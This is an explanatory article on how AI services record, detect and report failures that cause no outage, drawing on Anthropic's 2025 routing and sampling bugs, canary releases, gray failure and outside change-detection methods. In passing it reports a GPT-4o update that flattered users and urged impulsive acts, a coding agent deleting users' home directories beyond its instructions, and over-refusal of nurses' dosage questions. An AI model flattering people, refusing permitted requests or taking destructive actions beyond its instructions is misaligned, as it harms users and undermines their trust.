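# Incident reports, rollbacks and logs for AI failures, including failures that cause no outage

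## How AI services are run, and what is written down when they fail

Companies that run AI systems for the public record how those systems behave, and write further records when something goes wrong. Most of the practice comes from site reliability engineering, which Google developed more than twenty years ago to keep large web services running. A web service that fails usually stops answering or returns an error. An AI system can fail that way too, but it can also answer every request on time while the answers get worse, or while an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) does things nobody asked for. Engineers call the written account of a failure a post-incident report or postmortem. Its usefulness depends on what the operator recorded beforehand and whether the operator knows which parts of the system could have changed.

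### The parts that produce an answer

A chatbot or coding agent runs on a model whose weights are billions of numbers that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the weights in stages, and the last stage, post-training, gives the model most of its manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then give it prompts, score its responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The mix of signals therefore affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with several other changes, and the new GPT-4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them into impulsive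 acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination made the model sycophantic.

Everything else sits outside the weights, including the system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two models scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a later, broader round of tests, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

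The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning on each turn, so that it has a record of why it made an edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it on every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. A separate change on March 4 had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026).

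Sampling settings control how the software picks words using the model's probabilities. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software draws each token at random. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens; at zero, the software always takes the top one. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability (p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ …) and keeps the first k, where k is the smallest number for which p₁ + … + pₖ reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

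The chips a model runs on can also affect its output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company runs the same models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equal quality on all of them. On the TPUs, the models computed probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes didn't, and that token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code, believed they had removed the root cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This bug gave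 wrong results only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A model's name identifies only one part of the system a user interacts with. A version specific enough for an engineer to reproduce an answer has to include the post-trained weights, system prompt, harness, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. Two people who use "Sonnet 4" on the same afternoon may therefore be using different versions.

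### How a change reaches users

Most incidents at Google begin with a push of new software or configuration, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's reliability workbook. Operators have to keep making changes, so they release them gradually.

By its own account, in spring 2025 OpenAI tested new versions of its models on fixed datasets, had experienced staff try them, ran safety evaluations, and then ran a trial with a small number of users before full release. The user trial was an A/B test, in which some people got the new version and others kept the old one, and the company compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The GPT-4o update went through all of these steps. The dataset tests found no problems, and the users in the trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed that impression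 against the good results and released the update.

A canary release also splits the traffic, mainly to find out whether the new version is broken. Google defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, and its evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. If a new release fails on 20% of requests and gets 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, instead of the 20% it would be if the release were deployed everywhere. Fewer users are affected, but the fault is hard to see in the overall rate, so engineers compare the canary with the control directly and roll the release back if the two differ too much. Google also strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their signals can contaminate each other.

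A canary can catch only problems that affect the measures engineers compare. For a small web service, Google lists processor use, memory, return codes (the numbers with which a server reports success or error), response time and correctness as possible measures, and picks return codes and response time as the best. These suit a service that looks up prices, because a broken release will usually produce errors or delays. But a language model that starts giving poor advice still returns a success code. In 2025 Anthropic used canary groups, benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and none of them caught its three bugs. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations did not register the decline.

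### Four kinds of record

Health metrics are running counts and timings, such as how many requests arrived, how many failed and how long the answers took. When a metric leaves its expected range, monitoring software sends an alert. Logs are time-stamped entries that each component writes as it runs, and a trace links the entries from one request. An incident record is the working document for a response. Google's *Managing Incidents* gives someone the job of keeping it accurate and current during the response, and many companies also publish a shorter version on a status page. The post-incident report comes last, and Google's engineers begin it as soon as the incident is over, according to *Incident Management Guide* by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues.

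These records treat the same event differently, as a routing error at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 shows. Suppose that on August 31 a programmer sent a short question to Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's routing software forwarded it to a server configured for very long inputs. The answer was worse than it should have been. Anthropic has not published its dashboards from that day, but they would ordinarily count a request as successful if the server answered at normal speed.

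The router's log would name the server, the server's log would give its configuration, and a trace would link the two. An engineer could see the mismatch in that trace, but first needed a reason to look. Reading the conversation was harder still, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic published the incident record on its status page as *Model output quality* (2025), adding time-stamped entries as the status moved from "Investigating" through "Monitoring" to "Resolved" on September 17. The programmer's question was one of the affected Sonnet 4 requests, which an early entry put at "a small percentage" of those made between August 5 and September 4. The software developer Simon Willison copied that entry on his blog (Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*).

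Anthropic's post-incident report of September 17 replaced the phrase with figures. The fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The report also revised the dates. Anthropic had deployed a fix on September 4 but did not finish rolling it out across its own platform until September 16. The early status entry had made the fault look smaller and shorter than it was.

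Most requests never produce a record of the third or fourth kind, because both require somebody to declare an incident. Metrics and logs accumulate automatically, but they cover only what an operator chose in advance. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues acknowledge in *AI in SRE*, a Google paper, that conventional monitoring finds the kinds of failure engineers already know, because engineers add alerts mostly in reaction to past trouble. Google now runs a system called Detectr that groups complaints from social media, support tickets and forums to catch what the metrics miss.

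### Incidents, outages and severity

An incident is an event that an operator has formally declared to need a response and a record. An outage is a period in which a service does not respond, or responds with errors or long delays. Most unexpected outages become incidents, but planned and announced maintenance shutdowns do not. A security breach can be an incident even when every server is working normally.

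Organisations define an incident differently. At Google, it is a problem that staff have escalated because it is too big for one person to handle and that needs an immediate, organised response, according to Sachto, Walcer and Yang (2022) in *Anatomy of an Incident*. They contrast this with the glossary of ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, which counts any unplanned interruption to a service or reduction in its quality. A slow decline in the quality of a model's answers would be an incident from the start under ITIL's definition, but under Google's only once somebody judged it urgent.

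Sachto and colleagues warn that people hesitate to declare incidents if managers measure a team by how many it declares, and that declaring late means losing data. They also observe that less experienced responders are less likely to declare an incident. They advise declaring early and closing the incident if it turns out to be nothing.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can easily go unrecorded. Sachto and colleagues describe a database backup that fails once because of a hardware fault and succeeds on the next run. They argue that even a ticket is unnecessary, because staff who learn to close such tickets unread will eventually do the same to one that reports a real problem. The argument is sound for backups that recover on their own, but following it leaves no list of the nights when the database had no fresh backup.

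Responders give each incident a severity level, which determines who is alerted. The scale in *Severity Levels*, published by the alerting software company PagerDuty, runs from SEV-1, the most severe, to SEV-5.

| Level | Condition | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical problem for a large number of customers, or a security flaw that exposes their data | Major incident response, notice to executives and the public |
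| SEV-2 | Critical problem that affects many customers' ability to use the product | Major incident response |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function for a minority of customers, or a fault likely to become SEV-2 | Urgent page to the team that owns the service |
| SEV-4 | Minor problem that needs action but does not affect customers' ability to use the product | Low-urgency page |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic problem or bug that does not affect customers' ability to use the product | A ticket |

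PagerDuty's severity scale depends on whether customers can use the product. Read literally, it would rate a coding assistant that still answers, but answers worse, as SEV-5. However, PagerDuty also treats any event as SEV-2 if an employee thinks it needs an incident response, and it tells other companies to write their own definitions with specific percentages of users. An AI company that copied the scale unchanged would rely on an employee's judgment to rate worse answers above SEV-5.

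### The post-incident report

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its 2016 book on site reliability engineering, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. A root cause is a condition that was necessary for the failure and whose removal prevents a recurrence. An incident may have several. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares the report widely so that people who weren't involved can learn from it.

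Google's central rule is that the people writing an incident report blame nobody. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, and they ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the rule to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and follows it because people who expect punishment keep quiet about problems.

Google's later workbook has a chapter with the same title, *Postmortem Culture*, which applies the rule to a real failure. A maintenance program was retiring a rack of machines and had already wiped their disks when a later step failed. When engineers reran the program, the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. The chapter compares two reports on the event. The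 bad one blames a single engineer and proposes making humans less error-prone. The good one focuses on the design that let one command affect so many machines, and proposes preventing any single operation from doing so. A similar failure occurred three years later, and Google credits the original follow-up work with making it much smaller. That is a company's account of its own success, based on one pair of incidents, but the mechanism is plausible because a limit on a command still works after the engineer has left.

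AI companies write in the same way. OpenAI said that releasing the April 2025 update was the wrong decision and did not name the people who decided to release it.

Because reports cost time, Google's teams decide in advance which events require one. The 2016 chapter lists these common triggers:

- downtime or degradation that users can see, beyond a certain threshold
- data loss of any kind
- intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release or rerouting traffic
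- a resolution time above some threshold
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person discovered the incident by hand

Anyone with a stake in an incident may also ask for a report. The completely rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) came out in October 2026 and has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps, a failure that was obvious to users.

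Most of the triggers suit services that visibly break. Software can count downtime and lost files, but a team that measures only errors and delays can't set a degradation threshold for the quality of answers. Resolution time needs a starting point, and the first of Anthropic's 2025 bugs had been live since August 5 when the company opened its investigation late that month. The remaining two triggers can also cover less visible failures. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o was a release rollback, and Anthropic learned of its bugs from users, which Google would class as a monitoring failure. But both triggers take effect only after a person has noticed the problem, and a subtle failure that leaves availability, speed and error rate within normal limits sets off no alert for the engineer on call.

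## Failures in which the service keeps running

A subtle failure is a traceable departure from a system's intended or earlier behaviour that leaves availability, speed and error rate within normal limits. "Traceable" means that an investigator with good enough records could connect the departure to a particular cause, such as a new setting, a faulty server or a command the user never asked for. The definition includes both intended and earlier behaviour because operators often have only one of them to compare against. A new product has no earlier behaviour, and nobody writes down everything they intend a language model to do.

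### Where the definition draws the line

Subtle failures, unlike outages, don't change the health metrics. Vaughan (2026) describes a 3.3-fold slowdown in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user documented over eight days in July 2026. It belongs with the outages because anyone could confirm it by timing the responses. In the same month, OpenAI cut Codex's context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, which it described in its release notes as a correction. Some users objected, but the cut was not a failure, because OpenAI intended the lower limit. It could still cause a failure if it had unintended side effects. For example, the harness replaces older material with a summary when a session outgrows the window, and those summaries could start to lose users' instructions.

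Models give some bad answers even when nothing is broken. If 5% of a model's answers were bad in June and 5% are bad in July, the bad answers in July are ordinary errors. If a faulty server raises the rate to 6%, that is a subtle failure, even though nobody could tell from reading the bad answers which ones the server caused.

The term "near miss" describes a failure's consequences, so it can apply to failures in the other categories. If a coding agent with a bad setting writes a dangerous line and a reviewer catches it before release, that is both a subtle failure and a near miss. It is still a subtle failure if the reviewer overlooks the line and the program destroys data, but it is no longer a near miss because it did harm.

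The definition of a subtle failure is useful only if "intended behaviour" means something the operator designed the system to guarantee. Otherwise every model error would count, since nobody intends a model to make mistakes. If a general chatbot invents a court case in a legal memo, that is therefore an ordinary error, although it may be serious enough for the operator to declare an incident. Now suppose that a legal research product looks up every citation in a database before showing it, and that a new release made the lookup return "found" for everything. One invented citation is then enough to establish a subtle failure, because the check should have stopped it. The user reads the same text in both cases, so an engineer needs the trace of the request to tell them apart.

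A model that refuses more requests after an update is difficult to classify because the operator may have wanted that. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of such shifts:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives to request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. The operator estimates D on a fixed set of test requests. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 requests change from an answer to a refusal, so that D is 4%. Under *RADE*, these 40 requests need inspection but don't yet count as a failure. If 30 of them ask for help with malware, and the operator meant the update to stop the model from giving such help, those refusals are the intended change. If the other ten come from nurses asking about drug doses, those refusals are a subtle failure. An operator that never recorded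 the update's purpose can't sort the requests this way afterwards. D also misses changes in content. If the new version still answers all 1,000 requests but answers them worse, D is zero.

An agent that finishes its task but exceeds its instructions will look successful in most records. The baseline is the user's instruction and the permissions that came with it, so one occurrence is enough to establish a failure, and the operator doesn't need to show that a rate has risen. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that this happened most often when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits what a program can touch. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that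 holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux called it an honest mistake, but the deletions fit the definition of a subtle failure rather than ordinary error, because users did not expect them and engineers had traced them to a configuration and a specific operation. Such cases are harder to judge when the instructions are vague. "Clean up this project" might permit some deletions, and two reviewers with the full transcript could still disagree about how many.

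### Gray failure

Cloud engineers had a similar problem before language models became products. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) described faults at Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which a component malfunctions without stopping. They wrote that, in their experience, such faults were behind most cloud incidents, but they gave no count. In their model, an observer is the part of a system that checks its health, and an app is any program or person that uses the system. Gray failure occurs when the system appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer, a mismatch they call differential observability.

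| | App finds no problem | App finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds no problem | No failure, or a latent fault | Gray failure |
| Observer finds a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other visible failure |

In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections, which can happen because of a driver bug. The failure detector checked for a regular signal from each machine, but that signal travelled by an internal route that bypassed the broken connection. The detector therefore kept reporting the machines as healthy, and no recovery began until a customer complained. Similarly, a success code from a language model confirms only that the server responded.

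Huang and colleagues also showed how a fault in one small part can affect nearly every user. Suppose a network has n core switches, one of which is silently dropping data, and each user request splits into m smaller ones. The chance that at least one of these crosses the bad switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ. With four switches and ten smaller requests, it is 94%. Adding switches can make the problem worse, because each new switch may also malfunction without stopping.

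Gray failure overlaps with subtle failure, but it also includes severe slowness that the operator's monitors miss, which the definition of subtle failure excludes. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) covers this kind of slowness in hardware, such as processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power. It draws on 101 unformatted text reports by engineers who still remembered the incidents, which suggests that little of this history existed in structured form.

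The top left cell of the table counts a fault that neither side notices as no failure, or at most a latent one. That is reasonable for a disk, because a program that can't read a file gets an error at once. But people often ask a model questions because they don't know the answer, so a faulty model can mislead them without the operator or the user noticing. Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures tend to grow until the system goes down, as when a program slowly uses up a computer's memory, and monitors then detect the failure. A bad sampling setting, however, can keep producing worse answers indefinitely without taking the system down.

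*Gray Failure* recommended watching several signs of health instead of one, sending test requests that imitate what apps do, and combining observations from many parts of the system. Li and Huang (2024) presented further cases from Azure in a conference talk with the same title.

### Anthropic's three bugs

The drop in the quality of Anthropic's models in August and September 2025 is one of the most fully documented subtle failures in a commercial model. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some guessed that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because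 of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three overlapping bugs.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing software sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5, worse from August 29 | Sonnet 4 | New routing logic from September 4, complete on all platforms by September 18 |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers made unsuitable tokens likely | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
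| New sampling code exposed a compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The routing bug grew from 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to 16% in its worst hour after Anthropic changed its load balancing on August 29. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted, partly because each user could send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or 30%, chance of at least one misrouted message. The messages were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's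 Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer there had little reason to believe the complaints.

The wrong TPU setting produced the most recognisable symptoms. It caused Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the setting back on September 2, but its status entry of September 9 listed only the other two bugs.

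The compiler bug existed before the release that exposed it. In December 2024, engineers had written a workaround for tokens that went missing when the temperature was zero. The workaround seemed unnecessary once they had corrected the mismatch in the TPUs' arithmetic. But the approximate search for the most probable tokens could produce the same symptom. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely tokens, but it sometimes lost the most likely one. Nobody knew about this second fault until the workaround was removed.

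Even then the bug was hard to isolate. Anthropic found that it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, although its status entry had already listed that model as affected. While investigating, the engineers discovered that an exact search no longer slowed the system as much as it once had, so they adopted it despite a small loss of efficiency.

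Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop partly because Claude recovers from many mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run a program, read the error message and fix the faulty line. A benchmark that grades only the finished program would record a success even if the user had a slower, clumsier session. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

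Anthropic's privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers needed to read bad answers to reproduce them. Loosening those controls would have left users less protected, and Anthropic chose instead to build tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

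The programmer Mike Hearn thought this list relied too much on evaluations. In a comment that appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, he noted that unit tests, small automatic checks that one piece of code gives the right result, seemed to be absent. His criticism is fair for the approximate search, because a program can compare its output with an exact search thousands of times a second without anyone judging the quality of an answer. But that bug disappeared when neighbouring operations changed, so an isolated test might have missed it, and no unit test of the search would have caught the routing error. All the figures in this case come from Anthropic, and no outside investigator has published a check of them.

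### How many answers it takes

An evaluation can miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests because the overall rate of bad answers barely changes. Suppose, using invented quality figures, that 5% of answers are normally bad and that the fault makes half of the affected answers bad. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises to 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%. If it affects 16%, the rate rises to 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 50% = 12.2%.

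An operator that grades a random sample of answers from before the fault and another from after it can estimate how large each sample must be. If p₁ is the earlier rate and p₂ the later one, the usual approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives the operator an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). To detect a rise from 5% to 5.36%, n must be about 59,000 graded answers in each period. A rise from 5% to 12.2% is 20 times as large, and detecting it takes only about 230 answers in each period.

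Real conditions are usually less favourable. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 5% of good answers as bad and misses 20% of bad ones. The apparent rates are then 8.75% and 9.02%, and the required sample size rises from 59,000 to about 174,000. Sticky routing makes this worse, because several answers from one conversation give less information than the same number from separate users.

Good records improve the odds of detection far more than extra grading does. If the records show which type of server produced each graded answer, an engineer can compare the misrouted requests, where 50% of answers are bad, with the rest, where 5% are. The same formula then gives a required sample of about a dozen answers from each group, although it is only a rough guide for samples this small. The engineer must know to group by server and must oversample the rare group, since a random sample would need about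 1,500 requests to include a dozen misrouted ones.

### What an operator can detect from inside

Health metrics cover every request and take almost no resources to collect, but they measure only whether and how quickly the service responds. OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026) is a typical status entry. Compaction is the step in which Codex summarises a long session, and in June 2026 it became slow enough for OpenAI to declare an incident. If compaction had run at its usual speed but left out half of each user's instructions, the timings would not have changed. OpenAI also warns on the page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, so even an obvious failure in one small group can be hidden by the average.

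Repeated benchmarks measure quality directly. Using the same questions each time removes one source of noise, but the results still vary. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them, so even a supposedly harmless speed improvement turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose counting those flips instead of comparing total scores. Let b be the number of questions the model answered correctly before a change and wrongly after it, and c the number that went the other way. If the change did no harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b/(b + c) should be close to one half.

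For example, suppose a model answers 10,000 questions before and after a change and gets about half right each time, but 540 answers flip from right to wrong and 460 flip from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 0.8 percentage points. An engineer who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would calculate that chance produces a fall this large about 13% of the time. But if flips in either direction were equally likely, 540 or more of the 1,000 would be from right to wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Counting the flips therefore gives much stronger evidence, from the same data, that the change made the model worse.

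Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried their test on a version of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B that stored part of its working memory in a smaller, less precise form. Accuracy fell by 0.79%, and the probability of a result like that arising by chance was below 2 in 100,000. They report that the method can identify drops as small as 0.3%. They also recommend removing questions that almost never flip, since these take compute to run and add no information. They cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful questions.

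No statistical test can find a fault that a benchmark's questions never reach. In early August, about eight of every thousand questions sent through Anthropic's live router would have reached a wrong server, compared with none sent straight to a test server. Agent benchmark scores are also noisier because they depend on the computers used, and Anthropic notes that two agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test. Benchmarks also measure only what they grade, so an update could make a model's code harder to maintain without changing its score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and concluded that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

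Grading a sample of live traffic avoids both the artificial questions and the artificial route, because the sample contains users' real questions and the answers from the servers that handled them. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, separates these quality measures from performance measures such as response time, and suggests that either a labelled sample or a second model acting as judge can supply the grades. But users never ask the same set of questions two weeks in a row, so the operator can't use the flip test unless it replays old requests. The rate of bad answers may also rise without any fault, for example if students return in September with harder questions. Grading also requires a person or a model to read private conversations, and detecting a rare fault takes a very large sample, as the 59,000 answers show.

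User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as Thai characters in an English answer. They are free and come from people who know what they wanted, but they are hard to interpret. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some people describe a tool that hangs and ask whether there is an outage, while others say that the quality of its work has fallen. When the Codex team investigated similar complaints in October 2025, it found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the reports to a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features, and several smaller problems. Complaints also miss some errors, because users don't report wrong answers that they believe.

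### What outsiders can detect

Businesses and researchers who use a model through an API, the interface through which programs send it requests, can't inspect the provider's servers, so they can only check the model by sending prompts and studying the responses. They have reason to check. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a model with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Until recently, the cost of checking put most people off. A project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

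Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model. Some providers return, with each token, the log probabilities that the model assigned to it and to the most likely alternatives. These numbers vary slightly between requests, but their averages stay stable as long as the model doesn't change. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. It then repeatedly shuffles the results between the two periods to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a small benchmark.

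The group applied the method to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve particular models) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked several providers about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The researchers could therefore count shifts in outputs but couldn't determine how many were faults. The method also requires log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

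*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. At temperature zero, a model should always begin its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the first token varies from one request to the next. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, so that a prompt that used to produce both tokens produces only one. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, then took three new answers to each at every check. Even if the model hasn't changed, three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all match by chance one time in four, so the method averages over all five prompts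 rather than relying on one.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses a larger sample, sending 800 short requests for each check. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far they differ from an earlier set. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change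 at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At DeepInfra, another provider, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 registered as a change. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether an endpoint has changed or is always somewhat unstable.

All these methods detect changes, but they can't distinguish a fault from an improvement. They also work best when a change affects every request. In early August 2025, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. If someone had run the border-input test then, with its 15 requests per check, each check would have had an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and one odd answer would hardly have changed the average.

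Research on providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model has begun to deal with changes that affect only some answers. Older tests compare whole collections of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), for instance, counts the characters that must be replaced to turn one answer into another, and compares the counts between the API's answers and a trusted copy's with the counts within each collection. A test proposed in 2025 generates about 100 reference answers to each prompt and, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, checks whether the API's answer ranks among them as a random draw should. Both tests look for a shift in the collection as a whole, and a few answers from another model barely change it.

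*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer separately by how improbable it is under a local copy of the advertised model. It then adjusts for harmless differences in settings, such as temperature, that shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that remain extreme. With 200 requests and a substitute model answering 10% of them, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different models and settings, while the two older tests never did in the comparisons that included them. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers believed were serving the advertised model.

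When the substitute answered only 5% of requests, detection ranged from 0% to 96%, depending mostly on how closely the substitute resembled the real model. Even 5% is six times the share that Anthropic's routing bug affected at first. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic could have run it on Sonnet 4. It doesn't account for a provider that tries to hide the substitution, either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider could recognise test questions and answer only those with the advertised model.

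Businesses that build on someone else's model can test an update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it meets the customer's standards for safety and performance. This works when the provider announces a version and keeps the old one available. It would not have stopped the routing bug, because the model name stayed the same and there was no update for customers to block.

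## Why these failures are seldom kept on record

A subtle failure enters the lasting record only if it passes five stages. The operator's software must capture evidence of it, somebody must notice it, and somebody must declare an incident. The evidence must then last until an investigator needs it, and the operator must decide to publish an account. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar funnel between a harm and a public incident database, in which the biases at successive filters multiply. If each of the five stages let through 80% of failures, about 33% would reach the public, and if each let through 50%, about 3% would. An outage passes the early stages easily because it sets off alerts and customers complain.

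### Capture

A busy service produces more traces than its operator wants to pay to store, so monitoring software usually keeps a sample. Head sampling selects traces when requests begin, before their outcomes are known, while tail sampling selects them by outcome after the requests finish. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes sampling as a way to control storage costs while focusing on valuable traces, such as those with errors or unusual delays. It advises operators to apply the rules for errors and slow requests first, then randomly sample the remaining traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, gives similar advice. In one example configuration from the monitoring company Datadog, sampling cuts the volume of traces by about 98%.

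This works well when a failed request looks different from a normal one. But a wrong answer that arrives on time with a success code looks normal, so the software nearly always discards its trace.

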